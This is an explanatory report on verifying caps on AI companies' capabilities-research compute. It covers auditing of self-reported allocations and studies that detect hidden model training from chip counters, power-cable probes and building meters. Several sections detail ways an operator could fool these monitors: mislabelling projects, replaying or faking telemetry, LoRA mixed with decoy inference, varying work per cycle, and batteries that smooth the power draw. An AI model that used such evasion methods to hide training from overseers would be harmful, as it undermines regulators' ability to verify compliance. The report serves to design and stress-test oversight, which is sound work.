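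A company may decide to train on customer data long after the customer has left. A conversation logged as customer use in January could become training data in March, and Dean and Larsen would count it toward capabilities even if the company had paraphrased it first. By then the January reports would be public. If the company had been close to the cap, correcting those reports would put it over the cap for a period in which it had seemed to comply.

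### Errors close to the cap

Even honest reviewers will mislabel some jobs, and their mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose they recognise 95% of capabilities compute and wrongly put 5% of the other active compute in the same category. A company whose true share is exactly 20%, with 7% idle, would report:

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 73% ≈ 22.7%

The company would seem to have exceeded a cap that it had met. The same reviewers would report about 64% for a company whose true share was 66%. A cap increases the amount of other work, so there is more of it for reviewers to mistake for capabilities work.

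A regulator who knew these error rates could correct for them, but a company under a cap has a reason to change them. Its employees can do so without lying. If they learn that reviewers pass projects with "robustness" in the description, they will start to describe their projects that way. Dean and Larsen call this Goodharting, after the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it.

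### Publishing and auditing the figures

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. It would give the compute allocation, the methods and conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random so that projects using more compute were more likely to be picked.

In the capped example, non-capabilities R&D takes 11% of all compute. If one of those 11 percentage points were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 94% of the time. However, the company writes the descriptions, and if readers recognised only one in five of the mislabelled projects, their chance of catching any would fall to about 42%. The sample also omits customer use, which takes about half the compute.

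As a first step, Dean and Larsen would put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The maximum fine there is $1 million per violation, so they want to move the disclosure as soon as possible to financial filings or a law with serious penalties. They expect that a chief executive and a board who had to sign the disclosure would make their own staff check it. That would help expose conspiracies that the leadership did not know about, but would not stop a chief executive who wanted to deceive the auditor.

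The auditor's first job is to check that the visible chips are doing what the company says. Lifland adds a second job, which is to make sure there are no hidden chips. Suppose a company reports that 20,000 of its 100,000 chips do capabilities work, but it has another 6,000 that the auditor doesn't know about. If all the hidden chips also do capabilities work, the true share is 24.5% rather than 20%, even though every entry in the log is correct. The auditor would need purchase records or physical evidence to find the hidden chips.

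Auditors would need far more access than a published report gives. The AI Futures Project imagines them working like privileged employees and interviewing staff, with legal protection for whistleblowers. AI systems could read some of the records for them, because an operator can wipe an AI's memory after the audit.

Outsiders can estimate part of the allocation without such access. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates OpenAI's spending on R&D compute from its tax filings and data from Epoch AI, then converts the dollars into operations. The estimate covers training and experiments but not inference, and it assumes that inference spending was zero in 2018 and 2022. An auditor could compare a company's R&D total with an estimate like this, but could not tell from the spending figures which research was for safety.

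### What the 6% figure means

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. A company that has to move 46,000 chips to less valuable uses has much more to gain by mislabelling its work than a company without a cap.

They argue that additional auditing measures could keep error at about 6% "even under significant adversarial pressure". They do not say in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 20% might really be at 26%, which is 30% more capabilities work than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be at most 21.2%. That would be remarkably accurate, given that the European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are off by 30%.

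Under the first reading, a regulator could not tell whether a company had complied if its reported share was between 14% and 26%. To be sure that no true share exceeded 20%, the regulator would have to cap the reported share at 14%, which would deny honest companies almost a third of their allowance. To avoid ever accusing a compliant company, the regulator would have to wait until the reported share passed 26%.

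On either reading, the 6% is an estimate based on argument, not measurement, for an auditing system that nobody has built. Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by a frontier company, so the estimate depends on unproven methods. A company and its auditor could test the figure by having one team disguise a known set of capabilities jobs and measuring how much of the compute the auditor misclassified.

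Other writers disagree about how much auditors can already verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what can be checked now or in the near future. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* claims that inspections of whole laboratories already make a slowdown technically possible. Both claims are more plausible for separating training from inference than for separating capabilities research from safety research, because the second distinction depends on the content of the work.

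*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a paper on verification between hostile states, argues more directly that aggregate figures, such as the fraction of compute used for training, reveal little about whether a country is obeying detailed rules. Verifiers would need tamper-evident records of individual workloads, as well as safeguards against hidden ones. VCAD partly meets this objection because auditors would see the log behind the published shares. But the company produces the log, and technology that reveals later changes to an entry cannot show that the entry was originally true.

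### Limits that need less sorting

The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal mostly avoids classifying research. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on "transparent" safety research, leaving 5% for anything else. They would have to publish the results of the safety research and, with limited exceptions, the code. A company that used the safety research compute to improve its models would therefore share the benefit with every competitor while paying the full cost itself. The auditor would mainly check that the company had published its work.

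Publication might also lead companies to keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to be acceptable even if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise the minimum if the safety work proved useful. Even with a 25% minimum, it assumes that transparent research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used on them directly.

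The AI Futures Project argues that corruption is easier to catch under compute rules than under judgements about risk, because compute rules are more black-and-white. This argument is fairly convincing for a rule about customers and published code, but less so for VCAD, which requires a reviewer to decide whether an experiment will improve a later model.

Regulators could also measure the models themselves. According to *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a metric for pacing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Regulators could judge an experiment by how good the resulting model was, without asking what the experiment was for. But a base model has not yet had post-training, so its perplexity would not reflect the gains from reasoning training, which can be very large.

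A fixed share also has a timing problem, even if auditors measure it perfectly. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that most of the delay from a constant limit comes while models are still relatively weak, and it would prefer the delay to come later, as they become more dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes adjustable limits on R&D compute for much the same reason.

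### Waiting for evidence of danger

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would delay the limits until there was evidence of danger. It would specify in advance which kinds of AI research done by AI systems were likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from those activities to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer.

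In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They want any measure to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. The 20% cap does well at avoiding that slowdown because it moves so much compute to customers, but it is poorly targeted because it counts compute used for any improvement in capabilities, including making a model better at reading medical scans.

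The two camps disagree mainly about when to impose limits. Lifland wants companies to begin pacing as soon as possible, while the Institute for Progress wants limits only if the danger materialises. The institute's approach relies on somebody noticing in time that a threshold has been passed, which requires good measurements of how far AI has automated research. Lifland also argues that conditional limits need almost the same verification as permanent ones, because a company that passes the threshold has to prove that it has moved its compute. Preparing the records early makes sense under either approach, and Fist and colleagues include transparency and verification among their priorities.

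Companies could publish their allocations voluntarily, but agreeing on a common cap would be riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law might treat such a cap as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Congress could require a cap, but 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit, expects that a president opposed to binding AI rules would veto it and that supporters would struggle to get the 67 Senate votes needed to override the veto. It suggests that Congress meanwhile ask executives under oath what models they are training and how much compute they are using.

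## Detecting training from chip telemetry and electric power

A company writes its own compute logs, so an auditor needs other evidence of what the chips were doing. Sensors can help with workload classification, which means deciding from measurements whether chips are training a model, running inference or doing something else, such as rendering video. They cannot distinguish capabilities research from safety research, as a pacing rule requires.

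Several of the schemes described so far depend on detecting training, including Seferis and Fist's method for adding up split runs and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows inference but restricts large-scale training. Between June and November 2026, four studies tested how well sensors can detect training, at points ranging from the chip to the power supply of a whole building.

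### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and roughly three times as much energy, because training requires a backward pass and inference does not. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint. A developer can spread the energy use over a longer period but cannot train the model without the backward pass. But the threefold ratio alone doesn't identify training, because the verifier doesn't know how much text the chip processed. A chip that used a lot of energy may have trained on one batch of text or run the model on three times as much text for customers.

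After the backward pass, the chip changes the model's weights in a step called the optimiser update, which inference doesn't have. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this step makes training stand out the most. It mainly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's current drops briefly.

Large training runs also leave a trace in a building's total power draw, because their chips have to work in sync. All the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, which draws about 30% less power, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for this pattern. Inference usually lacks it, because requests arrive irregularly and the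 software regroups them at every step.

Detectors mostly use the way readings change over time, because a snapshot of how hard a chip is working would not be enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 settings of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips report nine basic readings: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Software can collect these readings once a second without measurably slowing the chip. A more detailed profiling tool used in an earlier monitoring study made the chip's workload take at least 13 times as long.

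Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, using up to eight chips at once. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work, such as mining cryptocurrency or simulating physics. The researchers split the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. They used these to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. On runs excluded from its training data, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It flagged 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

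That false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. If it applied to every 30-second window, a chip running only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier could set a stricter threshold, which would miss more training, or combine the evidence from many windows, as later sections discuss.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier against them. They tested 20 families of disguise, including using the chip unevenly, imitating other kinds of work, mixing training with inference, and sharing the training among several chips. The original classifier, which had learned only from undisguised work, did badly against some of these, detecting one 6% of the time and another not at all. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

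A regulator would also face disguises it had never seen, so the researchers repeatedly left one family of disguises out of the classifier's training and then tested the classifier on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when including disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier's inner workings. The classifier did worst on those disguises, recognising 87% of one group and 43% of another, which combined a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains only a small number of parameters.

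Training on several chips was harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised multi-chip training, partly because the chips' exchange of data left extra traces. This is encouraging for frontier training, but every test ran on a single machine with up to eight chips, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The study covered only Nvidia chips, not those made by Google, Amazon or Huawei, and it did not test an operator who writes custom low-level code to control the chip more precisely.

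The bigger weakness is that software delivers the readings to the verifier. A cloud provider monitoring a customer controls that software, so the customer cannot easily alter the readings, but a developer that owns its chips can alter them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such a developer could invent the numbers, or replay a recording of permitted work while it trained a model, and no improvement to the classifier would help.

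Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a verifier would need against such a developer. The chip must provide its readings through a path that the operator cannot alter. It must sign them with a key built into the hardware, in a way that stops the operator from reusing old readings. And the verifier must confirm that the monitoring program is the original one, since the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the necessary tamper-resistant paths and verified monitoring software do not yet exist.

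Measuring power at the wall can detect some of what the chip's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's own. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Under four of the disguises, it used 180 to 230 watts because the computer's main processor was working hard to run them.

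### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can bypass the operator's software by measuring the electricity that enters each chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 traces covered 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open-weight language models, each doing inference and three forms of training. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

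A cheaper probe might work nearly as well. Almost all of the signal from AI work lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

They then recorded another 680 traces with four disguises. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, first with no disguises in its training data and then with the other three included. The last column shows how much each disguise slowed training, which the researchers reported for four of the models.

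| Disguise | Caught, no disguises seen | Caught, other three seen | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

A developer that loses 28% of its training speed needs 1.4 times as much chip time for the same run, and one that loses 69% needs 3.3 times as much. Breaking up the optimiser update reduced training speed by up to 56% without hiding anything.

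LoRA was the hardest to detect here too, because the optimiser update took up only about 1% of each trace. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the update's short, deep dip in current, which raised detection to between 98% and 100%. They tuned the rule to cause no new false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused some on recordings held back from the tuning. LoRA limits what a developer can achieve, since it leaves most of the model unchanged. It would hide fine-tuning better than pre-training, which has to set every parameter.

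The verifier owns the probe, so it does not have to trust the chip's readings. But inspectors need physical access to the chips, some way to show that nobody has tampered with the probe, and probably a permanent presence on site. The operator also has to trust the verifier, because researchers have used similar measurements to recover the structure and weights of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a monitoring system should not weaken a facility's security, and a fast probe on every chip would be hard to reconcile with that. A slow meter for the whole building should reveal much less.

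### Comparing the current with declared work

Both classifiers described so far learned to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried a detector that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what its chips will do, the verifier records that work, and the detector flags anything that looks different.

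Kimpson also used a coil on the power cable of one H200, but recorded continuously for a total of 23.4 hours. The declared work was idling and the two stages of inference, prefill and decode. In prefill the model processes a prompt, and in decode it generates the answer token by token. Kimpson trained the detector on recordings of all three, then chose the alarm threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of the five-second windows in a second set of recordings.

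The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, across five kinds of disguise. One disguise ran training alongside inference on the same chip, using spare capacity. In a test of continuous monitoring, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training within declared inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

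The false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. It generated text for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in that time, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. The model was also very small, with 168 million parameters. A company serving dozens of models would have much more computing work to declare.

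The method depends on what the reference recordings include. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which a verifier would at least notice. When idling was missing from only the first set, its unfamiliar pattern in the second raised the threshold so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have thought it was working well.

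A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by training during the reference recordings. When training made up only about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the detector stopped catching the best-hidden run. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings. They could also test the detector by running known training on the chip, but that training would have to closely resemble hidden training, because the detector set with contaminated recordings still caught more than 99% of openly run training while missing the hidden run completely. Inspectors would also need more than one recording session, because a detector that used references from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

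Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill but missed the best-hidden run entirely. The equipment may explain some of the difference, since the two laboratories used different sampling rates and filters. Still, a regulator could not safely use a classifier from one laboratory in another company's data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was at least 99% accurate on a chip model it had not been trained on, but they tested it only on their own workloads, none of which was disguised.

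The 2026 conference paper *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also tests a detector that learns from a single class of work, using power readings from one chip.

### Power at the building's meter

A probe on every chip would be impractical in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues consider a single meter on the building's power supply, which the verifier would own and seal. In a reading for the whole building, the brief dips on individual chips are hard to distinguish, and the meter mainly shows the chips alternating between computing and communicating.

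The rhythm is hard to track because it drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A simple test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of simulated training runs when the rhythm was steady, but 59% when it typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a wandering tone. They divide five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame they measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. They express this strength as the logarithm of its ratio to the frame's median. A path through the frames picks one frequency from each, and it loses one point for every step that it moves up or down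 the list of frequencies:

score = (total strength along the path − steps moved) ÷ number of frames

A computer finds the path with the highest score. If training slows down and its frequency shifts by one step, the path loses one point by following the shift, then gains from the stronger signal in every later frame. Random fluctuations seldom stay near one frequency for long, so a path that followed them would keep losing points. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

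The researchers set the threshold so that the tracker would wrongly flag 1% of five-minute windows, or about three a day. At that setting, it detected every undisguised run under moderate drift and 96% under extreme drift.

Detection needs only a modest meter, one that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because a full training cycle fits inside one reading and its ups and downs cancel out. The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter also must not suppress power fluctuations near the frequency of the training cycle.

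Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid a large share of it. The most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute windows. It did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from each token. In a test, a small language model needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. Another version needed 267% more compute and hid only 55% of the windows. Irregular pauses, a more obvious trick, hid at most 24% and more than doubled the training time.

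If the 93% figure held for frontier models, it would add about $129 million to the cost of the earlier $139 million example run. But the test model had only 30 million parameters, and the researchers tried a limited number of schedules. A later section covers how much of this hidden training a verifier could catch by watching for a whole day.

All the power readings in the study are simulated. The model of training power comes from earlier work by Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real data. This is a serious limitation because the detection rates depend on how different training and inference look. In a real data centre, the verifier would also have to set the threshold from periods known to be free of training. As with the reference recordings, someone would have to make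 sure that the operator was not training at the time.

The study also leaves out batteries. An operator could place a large battery between the chips and the meter, charge it while the chips communicated and discharge it while they computed, so that the meter showed a steady load. This would not slow training, though the battery would be expensive and wear out. Data centres may also install such equipment for innocent reasons, because large, rapid swings in demand strain power grids. The verifier could respond by placing its meter between the battery and the chips.

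### How the four methods compare

| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on the chip, once a second | 1,404 runs; up to 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy across all runs; 3.1% false alarms | 43% recognised | The chip's readings and the software that delivers them |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil on a chip's power cable, 10 million readings a second | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised traces; 1 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught; 98–100% with the extra rule | Its own probe |
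| Kimpson | Coil on a chip's power cable, 200,000 readings a second | 23.4 hours; 1 chip | At least 99.9% of windows caught | At least 99.9% of windows caught | Its own probe and the reference recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building's power meter, at least 2 readings a second | Simulated power | At least 96% of windows caught; 1% false alarms | 27% of windows caught | Its own meter and the wiring behind it |

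The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because each study used different workloads and disguises. Kimpson's detector has the best figures, but Kimpson did not test it against LoRA mixed with decoy inference, which was the hardest case for both classifiers. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector.

Readings taken farther from the chip are harder to fake but less detailed. A verifier could combine the methods, since a disguise designed for one sensor may show up on another, as it did with the smart plug. However, every method requires a sensor at the site, so none can reveal a data centre the verifier does not know about.

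### Work that looks like training

Kimpson and colleagues also tested whether other activities could pass for training. They gave three classifiers more information than the tracker uses, and all three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then added five loads that would not improve any model, including a non-AI program with a cycle like that of training, inference requests arriving in regular waves, and a full training run whose results the operator discarded. Every classifier labelled all five as training in at least 97% of the traces.

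Ordinary businesses may produce similar patterns. Kimpson and colleagues mention groups of servers that only read prompts, and bulk jobs such as running a model through a large set of test questions. Many safety evaluations work this second way, so a company that tested its models thoroughly might set off more alarms than one that tested them less.

Hardware can cause false alarms too. The power controller on one A100 chip produced its own rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the workload varied. Gravitational-wave astronomers keep lists of such interference and discard any signal that matches. A verifier could do the same for each data centre, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training so that the signal matched an entry.

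The opposite error, mistaking training for inference, is likely with reinforcement learning because the model's attempts at tasks are inference. None of the four studies included reinforcement learning. If a company generated the attempts in one building and updated the weights in another, sensor readings from the first building could correctly indicate inference, even though most of the computation for the training happened there.

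Kimpson's detector avoids some of these problems by checking only whether the work matches the declaration. It correctly raised an alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip did undeclared non-AI work, so an alarm does not show that the undeclared work is training. It also flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates, so an alarm does not prove that the operator improved a model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts further questions but does not establish a violation.

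Correctly identifying training with a sensor does not reveal its purpose. A power reading also cannot show whether the developer filtered dangerous material out of the data or tested the model before continuing. An inspector needs to examine the content of the run to determine these things.

### Power and total computation

A data centre that may lawfully train models below a threshold will produce the periodic patterns of training every day, so the verifier needs to know how large the runs are. Energy use seems a natural measure of their size because every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a verifier who can see only the power draw and accepts that the declared work took place.

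But operations differ greatly in how much energy they use. In tests on an A100 chip, energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference comes from numerical precision, since 32-bit calculations use about 13.5 times as much energy as 8-bit ones. Even among 16-bit operations, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying.

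A verifier who knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers must therefore accept any total up to 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the operator's work really costs 1.10, it has 1.09 picojoules to spare for each declared operation. A hidden 8-bit operation costs as little as 0.51, so each declared operation can cover for about two hidden ones. The operator also gains some energy from the verifier's uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle:

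hidden operations ≤ (spare energy from declared work + spare idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the operator could hide up to 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform if it did only 16-bit work. The figure can exceed one because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This upper limit assumes that every factor takes the value most favourable to the operator at the same time. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 of capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work at the same settings, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

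These measurements come from a single chip, and the researchers read the energy from the chip's own counter. As a rough illustration, an operator who could hide 41% of the capacity of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about 28 days. An operator who could hide only 5.9% would need about 196 days. Rahman estimates that a run longer than four and a half months would be overtaken by a later run on better equipment. The operator hiding 5.9% would still pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 20 days.

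## Rules that require a signal to persist

A sensor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because most of the chips it monitors comply with the rules. Persistence rules address this by triggering a response only when a signal lasts, recurs or accumulates over a stated time.

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 chips, and 1% of them are training models in breach of a rule. She uses the classifier from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of everything else. In a single 30-second window she will flag 99 of the 100 offending chips, but also 303 of the 9,900 compliant ones. Only about a quarter of her alarms are true:

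share of true alarms = 99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

The fraction of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of chips in violation. With the same classifier, about 78% of alarms would be true at a base rate of 10%, but only about 3% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Suppose she acts only after three alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, she will still catch 97 of the offending chips, but a compliant chip has only a 0.003% chance of three false alarms. She can then expect less than one false flag, and over 99% of her flags are true.

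That figure covers one set of three windows, and a day contains 2,880 windows. Even with independent errors, about 8% of the compliant chips would produce three false alarms in a row at some point. She would have flagged about 760 of them along with the 100 offenders, so only 12% of the flagged chips would be violating the rule. Requiring five alarms in a row would cut the number of compliant chips flagged to about one a day.

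### Why errors repeat

In practice the errors are correlated. A harmless workload that resembles training will usually keep resembling it. If a company runs safety tests in regular waves all night and the classifier mistakes them for training at one o'clock, it will probably make the same mistake 30 seconds later. In the classifier's own evaluation, each window also shared half of its readings with the next.

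In the worst case, all 303 false alarms come from chips running work of this kind. Those chips will give a false alarm every time, so the share of true alarms will stay at about a quarter however many repeats the verifier requires. Even if only a tenth of the false alarms have this cause, about 30 compliant chips will always raise the alarm, and the share of true alarms cannot rise much above 76%.

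A second kind of sensor can help when repeated readings from the first do not. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes on different workloads, requiring both sensors to raise an alarm in the same window would leave about 98 true flags and 9 false ones. No number of repeats could do as well in either of the cases above. But some innocent workloads would set off both sensors because they physically behave like training.

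### Four simple designs

The simplest persistence rule requires a set number of consecutive readings above a fixed level. A *k*-of-*n* rule requires at least *k* of the last *n* readings to be above the level, consecutive or not. A running average compares the mean of the last *n* readings with the level, so it takes account of how high each reading is as well as how many are above the level.

A cumulative sum adds up the amounts by which the readings exceed a reference value. Readings below the reference value reduce the total, but it never falls below zero:

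new total = max(0, old total + reading − reference value)

The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit.

Suppose a meter scores a data centre once a day, ordinary work scores 5, and the level is 10. The cumulative sum uses a reference value of 8 and a limit of 10. The table shows when each rule would raise an alarm about four operators who change their behaviour on day 1.

| Daily scores | Three in a row above 10 | Three of the last five above 10 | Five-day average above 10 | Cumulative sum above 10 |
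|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 every day | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 3 |
| 12, 12, 5, repeated | Never | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| 9.5 every day | Never | Never | Never | Day 7 |
| 40 once, then 5 | Never | Never | Day 1 | Day 1 |

An operator can evade the first rule by pausing every third day, and the first three by staying just below the level. The last row could be a short, intense training run or a faulty reading, and the two rules it triggers cannot distinguish between the two.

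Rules that are harder to evade also tend to raise more false alarms. If the classifier has a 3.06% error rate and its errors are independent, a compliant chip is about ten times as likely to set off at least three alarms in five windows as three in three. But the three-in-five rule is much better at catching disguised runs. If a disguised run trips the classifier half the time, it has a 12.5% chance of setting off three alarms in three windows and a 50% chance of setting off at least three in five.

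### The anytime-valid test

If a verifier applies any of these rules continuously, each new check is another chance for a false alarm. An anytime-valid test keeps the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long she watches and whenever she stops. Kimpson and colleagues used one with their building power meter, which produces a score for every five-minute window.

They first compare each score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from a compliant data centre. This gives a p-value, which is roughly the share of compliant windows that look at least as suspicious:

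p = (1 + number of compliant windows with an equal or higher score) ÷ 5,001

They then convert the p-value into an e-value, which measures the strength of the evidence as a multiplier:

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window with p = 0.01 has an e-value of 5, one with p = 0.25 has an e-value of 1, and one with p = 1 has an e-value of 0.5. The test starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by the e-value of each new window, so suspicious windows raise the total and ordinary ones lower it. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Four windows at p = 0.01 bring the total to 625 and a fifth brings it to 3,125, so the alarm sounds after 25 minutes. The most suspicious window possible has an e-value of about 35, and two of those are enough to set off the alarm.

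The formula works because, in a compliant data centre, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the average e-value 1. The total then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching $1,000, no matter how long the game lasts. Similarly, a verifier who wants at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm can set the alarm to go off when the total reaches 10,000.

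In 2,000 simulated days of compliant work, Kimpson and colleagues' test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. With so few alarms, that is consistent with the intended 0.1%. The guarantee assumes that one compliant window's p-value does not affect the next window's. They warn that false alarms in a real data centre could be more correlated, for instance if a background load lasts for weeks.

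They also tried a *k*-of-*n* rule, which counts the suspicious windows in a fixed period. A compliant day has 288 windows, and about three should be suspicious at the 1% level. If the windows are independent, ten or more should be suspicious on fewer than one day in 1,000. This rule raised two false alarms in the same 2,000 days, but it caught fewer training runs. It also requires the verifier to choose the period in advance.

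### A day of disguised training

Kimpson and colleagues applied the test to their two most effective disguises, both of which vary the amount of work in each training cycle. They simulated 200 one-day runs with each disguise.

| Extra compute the disguise requires | Windows hidden | Runs caught within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267% | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
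| 93% | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% |

Watching for longer catches every run that uses the first disguise. Even the best-hidden runs produced suspicious windows at several times the 1% rate of a compliant data centre, so the evidence eventually accumulated. The second disguise uses fewer resources and works better. Of its 200 runs, 26 went undetected for the whole day. For 25 of these, the total did not grow on average, so running the test for longer would never catch them.

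The 13% escape rate is an average over runs whose power draw rose and fell at different speeds. The second disguise worked best when this rhythm was between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles per second, where the detector flagged only 1% to 7% of the windows. About 40% of the simulated runs should have fallen in that range. If all the escapes were in that range, an operator who could choose the rhythm would escape about a third of the time. The operator's choice is somewhat limited, because the rhythm depends on the model, the hardware and the size of the training batches.

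The disguise still required 81% extra compute, down from 93%, after the researchers tuned the training settings separately for the disguised and ordinary runs.

### Starting the test again

In these simulations, the training and the test began at the same time. A real verifier would probably have watched the data centre for weeks before any hidden training began, and the total would have shrunk in that time. Although the average e-value on a compliant site is 1, most individual values are below 1, and multiplying them reduces the total by about 18% per window in the long run. After one compliant day, the total is typically around 10^-24. A run with p = 0.01 in every window would then need more than three hours to set off the alarm, compared with 25 minutes at the start. After 30 compliant days, the same run would need about three and a half days.

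The verifier could avoid this by restarting the test every morning, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is limited to one in 1,000 per day, a compliant site could still have up to about a 31% chance of at least one in a year.

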